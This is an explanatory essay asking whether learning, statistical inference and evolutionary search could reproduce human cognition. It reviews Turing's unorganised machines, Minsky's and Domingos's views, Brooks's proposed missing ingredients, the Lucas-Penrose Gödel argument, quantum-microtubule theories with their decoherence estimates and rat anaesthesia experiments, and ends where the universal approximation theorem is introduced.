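# Could learning, statistics and evolutionary search together reproduce what brains do?

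## What exactly is claimed, and what would count as reproducing a brain?

Human cognition covers perceiving, remembering, speaking, reasoning and planning. Since the first computers, researchers have argued over whether machines could reproduce these abilities with methods that engineers already have. Three families of method dominate the argument. *Learning* changes a system's adjustable numbers, or a brain's connections, in response to experience during one lifetime or one training run. *Statistical inference* draws conclusions from uncertain data by weighing how probable each explanation is. *Evolutionary search* improves a population of candidates by repeated variation and selection, without computing a direction of improvement. The *sufficiency claim* is that these three, combined and scaled up, are enough to reproduce human cognition. Its opponents believe that cognition needs an *unknown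 mechanism* that present models lack, whether undiscovered physics, an unformulated principle of computation, or a biological process that modellers have left out.

### The three methods in miniature

The smallest learning system is a single artificial neuron. Give it two inputs, 1 and 2, and let it multiply each by a weight (an adjustable number) and add the results. With weights of 0.1 and 0.3 it outputs 0.7. If the right answer is 1, the error is 0.3, and a standard rule moves each weight in proportion to the error and to the input that the weight multiplies:

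$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta\,(t - y)\,x_i$$

Here $t$ is the right answer, $y$ the output, $x_i$ the input and $\eta$ a small step size. With $\eta = 0.1$ the weights become 0.13 and 0.36, the output rises to 0.85 and the error halves. After ten rounds the error is below 0.001. Large networks have many layers of such neurons, and a weight in an early layer affects the output only through all the layers after it. This makes it harder to tell which weights caused the error, a problem called *credit assignment*. The standard solution in artificial networks, *backpropagation*, passes error signals backwards through the layers so that every weight gets its own correction.

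In its Bayesian form, statistical inference applies one rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis $h$ once the data $d$ are in:

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

Suppose a listener in a noisy kitchen hears a word that could be "bear" or "pear". "Bear" produces the sound she heard 60% of the time and "pear" produces it 20% of the time, so the sound alone favours "bear" by three to one. But people in kitchens talk about fruit, and before hearing the word she would have put "pear" at 90% and "bear" at 10%. Multiplying each word's prior probability by the probability that it produces the sound gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for "pear" and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for "bear". The odds are therefore three to one for "pear", a probability of 75%.

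Evolutionary search needs neither an error formula nor probabilities. For example, a search could start with four six-bit strings and score each by its number of ones: 010010 scores 2, 110100 scores 3, 000100 scores 1 and 101101 scores 4. It discards the two worst, copies the two best, and flips one random bit in each copy. Suppose the copies become 110110, which scores 4, and 100101, which scores 3. One mutation raised the score and the other lowered it, but the average across the four strings still rose from 2.5 to 3.5 because the two worst were discarded. Repeating these steps eventually produces 111111. The weight rule usually needs far fewer trials when someone can write the error as a smooth function of the weights, because it calculates which way each weight should move, while evolutionary search flips bits at random.

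The same loop also works on things other than bits. The roboticist Rodney Brooks described two cases in *The relationship between matter and life* (*Nature*, 2001). Lipson and Pollack evolved simulated creatures made of bars and ball-and-socket joints, scoring them by how well they moved and mutating the most successful of each generation. A prototyping machine then built the resulting creatures, people attached the motors by hand, and the creatures crawled across real surfaces, controlled by the neural network from the simulation. Tom Ray's system Tierra had no written score. Programs competed for processor time inside a simulated computer, and copying errors supplied the variation. Parasites soon appeared that were less than half the length of the original program and relied on longer programs to copy them.

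### Turing's child machine

The idea of combining these methods is as old as the field. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had defined the abstract computing machine in the 1930s, wrote *Intelligent machinery* (1948) as a report for the National Physical Laboratory in London. He thought intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search. He distinguished intellectual search from cultural search, which a whole community carries out, and from "genetical or evolutionary search", which looks for a combination of genes with survival value as the criterion.

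The report also contains Turing's theory of learning, which is that the cortex of an infant is an "unorganised machine" that training can organise. Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, reconstructed how these machines work. The simplest is a large set of two-state units wired together at random. At each tick of a clock, every unit reads the states of two others and outputs 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. Circuits of such units can carry out any operation of Boolean logic. In a trainable variant, every connection has a switch, which an outside trainer uses to enable or disable it. Turing claimed that with enough units a network of this kind would do any required job. Copeland and Proudfoot found that the claim fails for the design as he wrote it, though a small change repairs it. The larger gap was that he had no procedure for deciding which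 switches to set, and he regarded training algorithms as a central problem. In 1954, the year Turing died, Farley and Clark at MIT ran the first computer simulation of a small neural network, with adjustable weights and a rule for adjusting them.

Turing got further with reward and punishment. Another of his unorganised machines starts with a mostly blank table of behaviour. When the machine reaches a blank entry, it fills the entry at random and marks it as tentative. A "pain" signal from the trainer erases all tentative entries, and a "pleasure" signal makes them permanent. Working on paper, Turing added an external memory to one of these machines and trained it into a universal computer.

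In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing combined learning and evolution in a plan to build a machine that could play the imitation game. In this game, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing reckoned that he could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they never had to discard any work. As a quicker method, he proposed writing a program for the mind of a child and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with rather little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. He didn't expect anyone to find a good child program at the first attempt, so experimenters would have to build one, teach it, and see whether the next did better. In his comparison with evolution, the structure of the child machine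 corresponds to hereditary material, changes to that structure correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment takes the place of natural selection.

Turing expected this to go faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a mutation that would cure it. Unlike the bit strings above, where nothing supplies a direction, his scheme has a human being to guide the search. Anyone who defends the sufficiency claim has to decide whether the engineers' intelligence only speeds up the search or contributes something the three methods could not have supplied. Turing also pointed out that if a teacher communicates only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given, so the machine needs another channel, such as a language in which to take orders.

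Statistical inference is the least developed part of the plan. Turing remarked that the machine might produce some of its own working rules by scientific induction, but he didn't elaborate. Statistical work soon followed, however. Copeland and Proudfoot mention a series of memoranda by Uttley, another British pioneer, on a probabilistic approach to neuron-like computation, the earliest from 1954.

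### One recipe or many

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, gave the most quoted version of the view that the mind has no secret ingredient. In *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), he asked what magical trick makes people intelligent and answered: "The trick is that there is no trick." He thought people rely on a great diversity of imperfect methods, some evolved and others developed by each person, which challenge one another and cover for one another's failures. His list includes machinery left over from fish and reptiles, several "instinctive" ways of organising behaviour around goals, new levels of management that grow when simple methods fail, techniques inherited through language and culture, and processes that suppress ideas which have failed before.

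The view came partly from the workshop. Singh, in *Examining the Society of Mind*, traces it to a robot that Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert tried to make see. No single method ever worked well alone. The robot could rarely make out an object's shape by vision, and it also had to exploit knowledge of which objects were likely to be there. (A Bayesian would reply that this is the bear and the pear again, and that one rule handles it.)

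Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, drew the opposite conclusion from a similar observation. Fast Forward Labs, in *Interview with Pedro Domingos* (2015), reported the central hypothesis of his book *The Master Algorithm*, which is that given enough data, one general-purpose learning procedure could work out everything people have ever known or will ever find out. His lecture slides, *Machine Learning and Intelligence*, divide machine learning into five schools, each with its own problem and preferred method for solving it.

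| School | Problem it solves | Core method |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolists | Composing pieces of knowledge | Inverse deduction |
| Connectionists | Credit assignment | Backpropagation |
| Evolutionaries | Discovering structure | Genetic programming |
| Bayesians | Uncertainty | Probabilistic inference |
| Analogizers | Similarity | Kernel machines |

Inverse deduction fills in a missing premise. Given that Socrates is human and mortal, it proposes that humans are mortal. Genetic programming is evolutionary search over programs or formulas, and kernel machines classify a new case by how closely it resembles stored ones. Domingos told Patel, for *Why the Future of Machine Learning Is a Master Algorithm*, that he does not believe any of these is the master algorithm by itself. He wants one algorithm that solves all five problems. The algorithm he sketches represents knowledge as weighted logical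 formulas, finds the formulas by genetic programming, sets the weights by backpropagation, and judges the result by its probability given the data.

The sketch therefore includes all three methods of the sufficiency claim and adds logic as the language they work in. Similarity has no obvious place in it. Domingos's hypothesis also differs in scope from the sufficiency claim. It includes future knowledge that no brain yet holds, such as a cure for cancer, but it concerns only knowledge, while the sufficiency claim covers everything in cognition. He offers it as a bet: "we're only going to find out if I'm right by trying."

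Minsky and Domingos disagree about how many mechanisms have to be found. Domingos thinks a single procedure is enough and data supply the rest, while Minsky thinks there are many mechanisms, which evolution had to find one after another. Minsky's view is compatible with the sufficiency claim, since evolution and learning produced this diversity. But if he is right, a general learner with a huge amount of data would still lack much of what a brain starts with, and evolutionary search would have to supply it.

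In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen discusses Minsky's argument against such an algorithm, which is that the brain has hundreds of distinct regions with different architectures and jobs. He finds the argument interesting but unconvincing, because comets and planets also behave very differently and gravity moves them all. He cites an experiment from 2000 in which Mriganka Sur's team rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That region developed a map of visual orientations, more disorderly than the usual one but clearly similar, and the ferrets could learn to respond differently to lights from different directions. This is decent evidence that pieces of cortex share some way of organising themselves around their input. As Nielsen admits,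 it is weak evidence for one algorithm behind all of intelligence, because the tests measured only crude vision. He also doubts that anyone will ever write an intelligent program in under a thousand lines.

### Brooks's four explanations

Minsky and Domingos both assume that the necessary ingredients are already known. Brooks was less sure. He complained in *Nature* that scientists simulate fluids, planets and nuclear explosions very well, but their models of living systems never work as well as biology does. He saw four possible reasons.

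The models might have a few wrong parameters. Perhaps neural networks would work much better with five layers of neurons than with the three that were standard in 2001, or artificial evolution would work much better with populations of 100,000 than with a thousand. Brooks thought this unlikely, because somebody would have stumbled on the right combination by then. Or the models might be below some threshold of complexity, and researchers have all the components they need but haven't yet put enough of them together. He doubted that this could be true of so many different aspects of biology at once.

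Computing power was the explanation for which Brooks had a recent precedent. The essential ideas behind Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, were already in a 1965 program, but that program could examine only a few thousand moves per second, while Deep Blue examined 200 million. Deep Blue had no planning stage and did nothing its predecessors had not done, yet Kasparov said it played as though it had a plan. Brooks allowed that more computing power might improve models of intelligence in the same way.

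These three explanations are more closely connected than his treatment suggests. He argued against wrong parameters on the grounds that someone would already have found the right ones, but nobody can discover that a much deeper network or a hundredfold larger population works better without a computer able to run it. If computing power was lacking, the failure to find good settings proves little. All three explanations also favor the sufficiency claim, since each would leave the methods as they are and require only more work or better machines.

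The remaining possibility was that the models lack something "fundamental and currently unimagined". Brooks compared this to simulating elastic balls without knowing about mass. The falling would look right, but the collisions would be wrong. He then divided this possibility into two.

*New stuff* would be an ingredient of living things that current science does not include, and finding it would be comparable to the discovery of X-rays. Brooks counted two attempts to explain consciousness as forms of it. He considered Roger Penrose's proposal about quantum effects in nerve cells a weak form, because it stays within known physics, and David Chalmers's suggestion of a new basic property of matter a strong one.

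*New mathematics* would need no new ingredient. Brooks imagined a society, isolated for a century, whose scientists have never heard of computation and find a working computer. They could attach probes and record correlations for years, as neuroscientists do with brains, but he strongly suspected that they would have to reinvent the idea of computation before they could explain the machine. That idea would not contradict their physics, and a good mathematician of the late nineteenth century could have learned it in a few days. Perhaps the study of perception or cognition lacks a similar idea. Brooks listed abilities that he thought depended on finding it: separating objects from their background, reading facial expressions and recognising objects in general. Trained networks have since become good at much of this. He conceded that the candidates proposed by then, including chaos theory and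 wavelets, had not brought the improvements people hoped for.

A year later, in *Beyond Computation* (2002), Brooks made the mathematical version his working hypothesis. Astronomers in the time of Copernicus and Kepler could describe the solar system with geometry and algebra, but they had no really good model of it until calculus was developed. Brooks suspected that the study of complex living systems still lacked its equivalent of calculus.

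### Three meanings of "no magic"

Brooks's division is useful because "there is no magic in the brain" can mean at least three things, and people who accept the slogan may still disagree on every substantive question.

*No unknown physics* means that the brain runs on physical laws that scientists already know. *No unknown principle* means that researchers have already formulated the ideas that explain how the brain's parts produce cognition. One can accept the first claim and deny the second, as Brooks did in 2002 when he proposed a missing principle that would be no more disruptive than computation was. An argument against Penrose's appeal to new physics therefore doesn't refute Brooks. The reverse error, which is equally common, is to conclude that the brain must do something no computer could because current networks lack some principle, when that principle might well run on an ordinary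 computer.

*No unmodelled biology* means that artificial networks leave out nothing in living brains that cognition depends on. This differs from both of the others because biologists may understand a process well while the network models ignore it. Turing had noticed the difficulty by 1950, when he wrote that chemical phenomena in the nervous system are at least as important as electrical ones. Blaise Agüera y Arcas gives the standard answer in *Ourselves*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*. He points to mathematical theorems showing that a larger network of highly simplified neurons can, in principle, approximate a network of complex spiking ones. These theorems guarantee only that a suitable network exists. The sufficiency claim also requires that the network be small enough to build and that some learning procedure can find its weights.

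The full sufficiency claim is that cognition needs no new physics, no new principle, and no biological process that the models omit. Evidence that it needs one of these would not necessarily show that it needs the others.

### Matching performance and matching mechanism

"Reproduce" can mean a *performance match*, where a machine does a task as well as people do by any means, or a *mechanism match*, where it does the task by the same internal steps as the brain. Deep Blue surpassed human performance at chess using brute-force search. Brooks thought it unlikely that people play chess that way, and few would disagree, so Deep Blue was not a mechanism match.

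Turing's imitation game tests only performance. Turing himself raised the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called the objection very strong, but set it aside because he thought it need not trouble us if a machine could play the game well. In one of his sample exchanges, the witness is asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, waits half a minute, and gives an answer that is 100 too low. To pass for a person, then, a machine would have to reproduce some human weaknesses as well as human competence, which the sufficiency claim does not require.

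The claim requires systems produced by the three methods to match human performance across the whole range of human abilities. Mechanism matches would be welcome but are not required. They matter more in judging the opposing view, where a machine's success is much stronger evidence than its failure. If a machine reaches human performance on a task without some feature of the brain, that feature is not necessary for the task, even if every human brain uses it. Failure is harder to interpret, because a badly tuned, undersized or underpowered model would fail in the same way as one that lacked a fundamental principle. Whether two systems match in mechanism also depends on the level at which one describes their steps, since they may pass through the same sequence of intermediate results and differ in every chemical detail.

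Whether a working imitation would *understand* anything is a separate question, which the philosopher John Searle made famous with the Chinese room in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined himself locked in a room with sheets of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. He follows the rules so well that his written replies pass for a native speaker's, yet he still understands no Chinese. Searle assumes a performance match from the start. A mechanism match that meant only running the same program as the brain would not satisfy him either, because he thinks a person could carry out the steps of any program without understanding anything. His target is what he calls strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. He accepts that machines can think, since he takes brains to be machines, but he denies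 that running a program is enough to make a machine think. The sufficiency claim concerns what a machine can do, so it could be true even if Searle is right.

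## Could the brain use physics that a computer cannot imitate?

One argument from physics would settle in advance whether a computer can do what a brain does, however the brain does it.

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system.
3. So a universal computer can do whatever a brain does.

The conclusion is weaker than the sufficiency claim. It implies that a suitable program exists, but not that learning, inference or evolution would find it. A system that a computer can simulate may still be impossible to model from data. However, if the conclusion were false, the sufficiency claim would be in serious doubt, because all three methods run on computers.

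Few people in this dispute reject the first premise. The second comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who proposed in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985) that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system that could really exist. By "perfectly" he meant that anyone who treated the computer and the system as black boxes, prepared them in the same way and made the same measurements would get the same results with the same probabilities. For a brain, this amounts to a performance match.

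### A conjecture about nature

Deutsch's principle is easy to confuse with the Church-Turing thesis, which is older and much weaker. In the common version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, a Turing machine, Turing's abstract computer, can carry out every "effective" computation, which means roughly any computation a clerk could do by following fixed rules with unlimited paper. The thesis covers only this kind of rule-following, so it has no direct bearing on physical systems such as storms or kidneys, and it applies to brains only if they work by such rules, which is the point in dispute. Piccinini's *Computationalism, the Church-Turing Thesis, and the Church-Turing Fallacy* discusses the mistaken argument that, because the brain is a mechanism, the thesis guarantees that a Turing machine can simulate the mind. The philosopher Jack Copeland named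 this the Church-Turing fallacy, and Piccinini finds perhaps the earliest example in John von Neumann.

Deutsch's principle would fill the gap, but it is an unproven conjecture about physics. Deutsch compared it to the conservation of energy, in that no single observation could contradict it but a well-tested theory incompatible with it would refute it. Such a theory, he suggested, might imply that a certain device can determine, within a fixed time, whether any given computer program will eventually stop, which no Turing machine can do for all programs. The theory would be wrong if an ordinary computer finished running a program that the device had classified as endless. A device of this kind is consistent with both logic and the bare postulates of quantum theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* mentions theorists who consider such processes physically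 possible.

Deutsch thought the little that physicists know favours his principle. If the thermodynamics of black holes is right, a system enclosed by a surface of area $A$ has a finite number of distinguishable states, at most

$$N = e^{Ac^3/4\hbar G}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, $G$ the gravitational constant and $\hbar$ Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$. For a sphere 14 cm across, about the size of a brain, the exponent is roughly $6 \times 10^{67}$. The number is finite, which is all the principle needs, but it gives no hope of simulating a brain state by state.

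An ordinary digital computer fails Deutsch's standard even for classical physics, because classical quantities vary continuously and a digital machine can only approximate them. Deutsch met the standard with a universal quantum computer, which can do some probabilistic tasks faster than any classical computer but computes exactly the same functions of whole numbers as a Turing machine. A person with pen and paper could work out its behaviour by multiplying matrices, though extremely slowly. So if the brain turned out to be a quantum computer, imitating it would take much more computation and might need different hardware, but it would still be possible. The second premise fails only if the brain uses physics that neither kind of computer can simulate. Roger Penrose believes that it does, based on an argument from logic.

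### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic has statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Turing proved a related result about machines. Given a machine M that answers yes-or-no questions, we can build a second machine, D, that ignores its input and runs M on the question "Will D ever answer yes?" If M answers yes, D never answers, and if M answers no, D answers yes. So M either answers the question wrongly or never answers it.

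A person watching this seems to have an advantage over M, because the person can see that if M never errs, it will never reply, so D will wait forever and the right answer is no. In 1961 the Oxford philosopher John Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue against mechanism, and Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In terms of M and D, the argument is as follows.

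1. Suppose that M never errs and can establish exactly the mathematical truths that a human mathematician can.
2. Then M cannot establish whether D will ever answer yes.
3. The mathematician can see that it won't.
4. So she can establish something that M cannot, which contradicts the supposition. M could have been any machine, so no machine matches her.

Turing had already answered an argument of this kind in 1950. He replied that people have only asserted, without proof, that the human intellect is free of such limits. He added that people give wrong answers too often to take much pride in a machine's mistake, and that whoever defeats M has defeated only one machine, while another may well answer the question about D correctly.

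The philosopher Hilary Putnam identified the faulty step in 1960, the year before Lucas published. The mathematician can see only that *if* M never errs, D will never answer yes, and M can prove that too. To conclude that D will never answer yes, she has to know that M never errs. But M is supposed to be a complete description of her own mathematical ability, perhaps billions of lines long, and she might not recognise it as hers, let alone be able to check it. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency either, so she and the machine may be in the same position on this point.

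Penrose answered that mathematicians correct their mistakes and that his argument concerns only what they can establish beyond doubt. In *Shadows of the Mind* he also gave a subtler version of the argument in which nobody has to inspect M. The mathematician supposes that she *is* M. Since she is certain that her own methods yield only truths, she concludes that M's methods combined with this supposition also yield only truths. She can then see that a Gödel statement about this enlarged system is true, although the system cannot prove it. But if she were M, the system could prove everything she can see to be true on that supposition, so she cannot be M.

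David Chalmers took this version seriously in a 1995 review and traced the contradiction to her certainty about herself. A simplified form of his point uses the sentence "I will never establish this sentence." If she established it, it would be false. She is certain that she establishes only truths, so she concludes that she will never establish it. But that conclusion is the sentence itself, so she has just established it. The reasoning does not depend on her being a machine. Anyone who is certain of their own soundness and reasons this way reaches the same contradiction, so the sensible response is to give up the certainty.

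The Lucas-Penrose argument therefore fails at step 3. Real mathematicians make mistakes, which their colleagues sometimes catch, and no theorem rules out a machine that could match them.

### Quantum states inside neurons

Penrose drew the other conclusion, that physics must contain something no computer can simulate, and he looked for it in quantum mechanics. A quantum system can be in a *superposition*, a combination of two states that would exclude each other in everyday life, yet a measurement finds only one of them. Penrose proposed that superpositions of different arrangements of mass are unstable and collapse by themselves, after a time of about

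$$t = \frac{\hbar}{E_G}$$

where $E_G$ is the gravitational energy needed to separate the mass from itself. He believes that no algorithm could reproduce the outcomes. Brooks counted the proposal as only a weak form of "new stuff", but the collapse rule is an addition to standard quantum theory.

Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, proposed that these events happen in microtubules, hollow tubes about 24 nanometres wide that form part of a cell's internal scaffolding. Their walls are made of 13 columns of a protein called tubulin. In the Penrose-Hameroff model, called orchestrated objective reduction, tubulin molecules go into superpositions of two shapes, compute together while the superposition lasts, and then collapse. Each collapse is supposed to influence the neuron, produce a moment of consciousness, and supply the non-computable part of human understanding.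 Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, report that the original version allowed 25 milliseconds per collapse, to fit a 40-per-second rhythm in brain recordings. That required about 20 billion tubulins, the number contained in a few thousand neurons.

Quantum superpositions are hard to maintain in the brain because it is warm and wet. When a molecule bounces off a superposed particle, it carries away information about the particle's position, and the superposition is lost for all practical purposes. Physicists call this *decoherence*. *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (Tegmark, 1999) estimated how quickly it happens.

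His first case was a neuron in a superposition of firing and resting. A neuron fires when sodium ions rush in through its membrane, so in this superposition every one of those ions is both inside and outside. Their number is

$$N = \frac{\pi d L f\,\epsilon_0\,(U_1-U_0)}{q h}$$

Here $d$ and $L$ are the diameter and length of the nerve fibre (10 micrometres and 10 centimetres), $f$ is the fraction of its surface without insulation (one thousandth), $h$ is the thickness of the membrane (8 nanometres), $U_1-U_0$ is the change in voltage (0.1 volts), $q$ is the charge of an ion and $\epsilon_0$ is an electrical constant. The formula gives about a million ions. A single ion would keep its superposition for about $10^{-14}$ seconds before a collision destroyed it. With a million ions, the first collision comes a million times sooner, after about $10^{-20}$ seconds. The electrical pull of nearby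 ions would also destroy the superposition, in $10^{-19}$ seconds. Neurons take between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$ seconds to fire, so the superposition disappears at least $10^{15}$ times too fast to matter.

For microtubules Tegmark considered a travelling kink in the tube's electrical polarisation, carrying about a thousand charges and superposed in two places at least a tube's width apart. The nearest ion destroys this state after roughly

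$$\tau \sim \frac{a^3\sqrt{mkT}}{N g q^2 s}$$

where $a$ is the distance to the ion, $m$ its mass, $k$ Boltzmann's constant, $T$ the temperature, $N$ now the number of charges in the kink, $g$ the constant in the law of electrical attraction and $s$ the distance between the two superposed positions. The result is about $10^{-13}$ seconds. He added that a better-protected quantum system elsewhere in the brain would not help, because it would decohere as soon as it communicated with the neurons.

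### The recalculation

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* (2002), agreed that superpositions of firing and resting neurons are unlikely, but said that their theory had never used them, or the kink. In their model the tubulin molecules change shape, and they argued that a separation the width of an atomic nucleus is enough, which makes $s$ about ten million times smaller than in Tegmark's calculation. They also treated tubulin as a dipole, whose positive and negative ends partly cancel, and accounted for water weakening electrical forces. Their corrected time was $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ seconds. They expected $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ seconds if a gel of the protein actin encases the microtubules during the computation and keeps ions at a distance. To address the problem of communicating with neurons, they proposed that the gel then turns liquid to let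 the result out.

| State or process | Duration in seconds |
|---|---|
| Superposition of a firing and a resting neuron (Tegmark) | $10^{-20}$ to $10^{-19}$ |
| Superposed kink in a microtubule (Tegmark) | $10^{-13}$ |
| Superposed tubulin shapes (Hagan and colleagues) | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ |
| The same, shielded by gel (Hagan and colleagues) | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ |
| One neuron firing | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ |
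| Collapse in the original Penrose-Hameroff model | $2.5 \times 10^{-2}$ |

The two sides' estimates differ by about nine orders of magnitude before accounting for the gel, and most of that is due to $s$. The decay time is inversely proportional to $s$, so making $s$ ten million times smaller makes the decay time ten million times longer. Hagan and colleagues' value for $s$ is a weak basis for so large a difference. They themselves mention an estimate that a tubulin changing shape moves its mass by a tenth of the radius of one of its two halves, which is around 0.2 nanometres. Using that figure in their formula reduces the time to something like a billionth of a second. They chose the nuclear width because it dominates the gravitational energy in Penrose's rule, but it isn't clear why a passing ion should respond to the same distance.

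They also objected more generally that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions decay *faster* as the temperature falls, whereas physicists have to cool their quantum devices to make superpositions last. *Quantum Models of Mind* (2004) replies that this objection is wrong about the temperatures at which the calculation applies. In any case, the critics' own formula contains the same factor, as they acknowledged, so if the objection is sound, it also undermines the longer times they calculated.

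According to Ma and Wang, the theory's supporters began allowing collapses after only $10^{-7}$ seconds in 2014, which is easier to reconcile with decoherence. But faster collapses require more mass, and this version needs about $10^{15}$ tubulins in one shared superposition. It must also explain how ten million collapses a second produce thoughts that take several tenths of a second. Supporters propose that the link is slow interference beats between microtubules vibrating at slightly different rates.

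In a reply to Tegmark with the same title, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), the physicist Henry Stapp argued that the estimate does not refute his own quantum theory of the mind, because his theory relies on decoherence. He stated explicitly that the effects he had in mind differ from those that quantum computers use. Tegmark's estimate therefore counts against quantum *computation* in the brain but does not refute every quantum theory of the mind.

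### Anaesthetised rats

On the Penrose-Hameroff model, anaesthetic gases work by disturbing quantum states in microtubules, so a drug that stabilises microtubules should delay unconsciousness. Khan, Huang and colleagues tested this on eight male rats in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (2024). In each session they put a rat in a chamber with 4% isoflurane, turned it on its back, and recorded when it first failed to get back on its feet within 30 seconds. After several sessions with dummy injections, every rat received epothilone B, a microtubule-stabilising cancer drug that reaches the brain, and the sessions continued for up to 22 days. The people taking the measurements did not know which injection a rat had received.

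After the drug, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness (95% confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds), with seven of the eight taking longer. The standardised effect size was 1.9, which is very large.

However, the drug sessions always came after the others, and rats can build up tolerance to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could explain at most about 40 of the 69 seconds. But four rats that never had the drug also slowed down by 69 seconds between their early and late sessions, though over a longer series. When the team left out eight outlying measurements, the confidence interval for the drug's effect became 13 to 43 seconds, which includes the 40 seconds that tolerance might account for. A control group receiving dummy injections on the same schedule would have separated the drug's effect from tolerance.

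Later reports are favourable, though not all are independent. *Conscious active inference II* (2025), from the same laboratory, says a mouse study "dramatically confirmed" that drugs acting on microtubules interact with isoflurane. Ma and Wang also say the mouse study broadly replicated the rat result with different drugs, and they cite evidence that surgical patients who have had microtubule-stabilising chemotherapy respond differently to inhaled anaesthetics. They still ask for larger, preregistered studies from independent laboratories.

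If the effect is real, it would show that microtubules matter for anaesthesia, but none of these experiments on animals or patients measured a quantum state. Microtubules carry materials inside neurons and help connections change, so a drug that stiffens them could alter a rat's response to anaesthetic through classical physics alone.

### How much of the brain would a computer have to copy?

Imitating a brain may not require tracking every ion, even though Deutsch's principle concerns perfect simulation. In 1950 Turing addressed a similar objection, that a machine with discrete states could not mimic the nervous system. The nervous system is continuous, and a small error about the size of an incoming impulse may make a large difference to the outgoing one. Turing took as an example a differential analyser, a continuous calculating machine, that is asked for the value of π. A digital computer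 could not predict exactly which digits the analyser would print. But it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, picking 3.14 a little over half the time, and an interrogator would have great difficulty telling the two machines apart.

The same reasoning applies to a brain at 37 °C. Heat constantly moves its ions, so their positions are never the same twice, yet a person still recognises her sister from one day to the next. Whatever recognition depends on has to persist despite this movement, so a simulation can leave out the ions' exact positions as long as it has the right amount of variability. Tegmark similarly concluded from his figures that there is nothing fundamentally wrong with modelling neural networks classically.

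One objection is that brains are chaotic. Stapp argued that the pattern of activity a brain settles into can depend on a few synapses, and therefore on where a few calcium atoms happen to be. If he is right, no simulation could forecast what a particular person will say next Tuesday. But the sufficiency claim only requires a machine that says something equally competent, just as the person herself might have said something else if a few atoms had been elsewhere. Noise makes it unnecessary to copy particles, but there are many levels of detail between a particle and a simple artificial neuron, and these arguments don't establish how much of that detail modellers can leave out.

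### What evidence for quantum cognition would look like

Quantum effects also appear to play a part in photosynthesis and in birds' magnetic sense, so finding them in living tissue would not be enough to show that the brain uses physics a computer cannot imitate. Ma and Wang want to see several anaesthetics weaken a quantum signal in microtubules, more so at higher doses and in proportion to how strongly each drug makes animals unconscious. Researchers should record the signal in living brains alongside ordinary measures of arousal, and rule out thermal noise as its cause.

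The existing data fall short of this. In microtubules in solution, energy from absorbed light travels about 6.6 nanometres. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* (2026), which is sympathetic to the theory, reports that two anaesthetics cut the distance to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres. Even 6.6 nanometres is less than the length of one tubulin pair, which is 8 nanometres, and the theory requires billions of pairs to act together.

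All of this concerns consciousness. To support a claim about cognition, an experiment would need to show that disrupting a quantum state makes an animal worse at a task, even when the neurons' ordinary chemistry and firing are left alone. The physicist Matthew Fisher's rival proposal, that the brain stores quantum information in the spins of atomic nuclei, might be testable this way, because swapping one isotope for another can change the spin and barely affect the chemistry. If the animal did get worse, engineers would have a reason to build quantum computers to imitate the brain.

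Showing that no computer could do the job would take stronger evidence, of the kind Deutsch described: a physical theory that has passed independent tests and implies that some process in the brain is uncomputable. No list of correct human answers, however long, would be enough, because a program could store them. Penrose's collapse rule specifies roughly when a superposition should end, but it has no worked-out law for which outcome occurs, so nobody can yet check whether a computer could reproduce the way outcomes are selected.

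## Has anyone proved that human cognition cannot be learned from data?

If Deutsch's principle holds, some program does what a brain does, but the principle does not guarantee that anyone could find that program by training a machine on examples. Two groups of researchers claim to have shown that nobody can. One argues that the search would take impossibly long, and the other argues that no collection of past examples contains what the machine would need.

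### A suitable network exists

People who expect neural networks to succeed often appeal to the universal approximation theorem, which Cybenko and, separately, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved in 1989. It concerns a network with one layer of neurons between its inputs and its outputs, which computes

$$g(x) = C\,\sigma(Ax + b)$$

Here $x$ is the list of inputs, $A$ and $C$ hold the weights, $b$ holds a constant for each neuron, and $\sigma$ is the fixed response that turns a neuron's total into its output. The theorem's general form applies as long as $\sigma$ is not a polynomial. For any continuous function, any closed and bounded range of inputs, and any tolerance above zero, some network of this kind stays within that tolerance of the function over the whole range.

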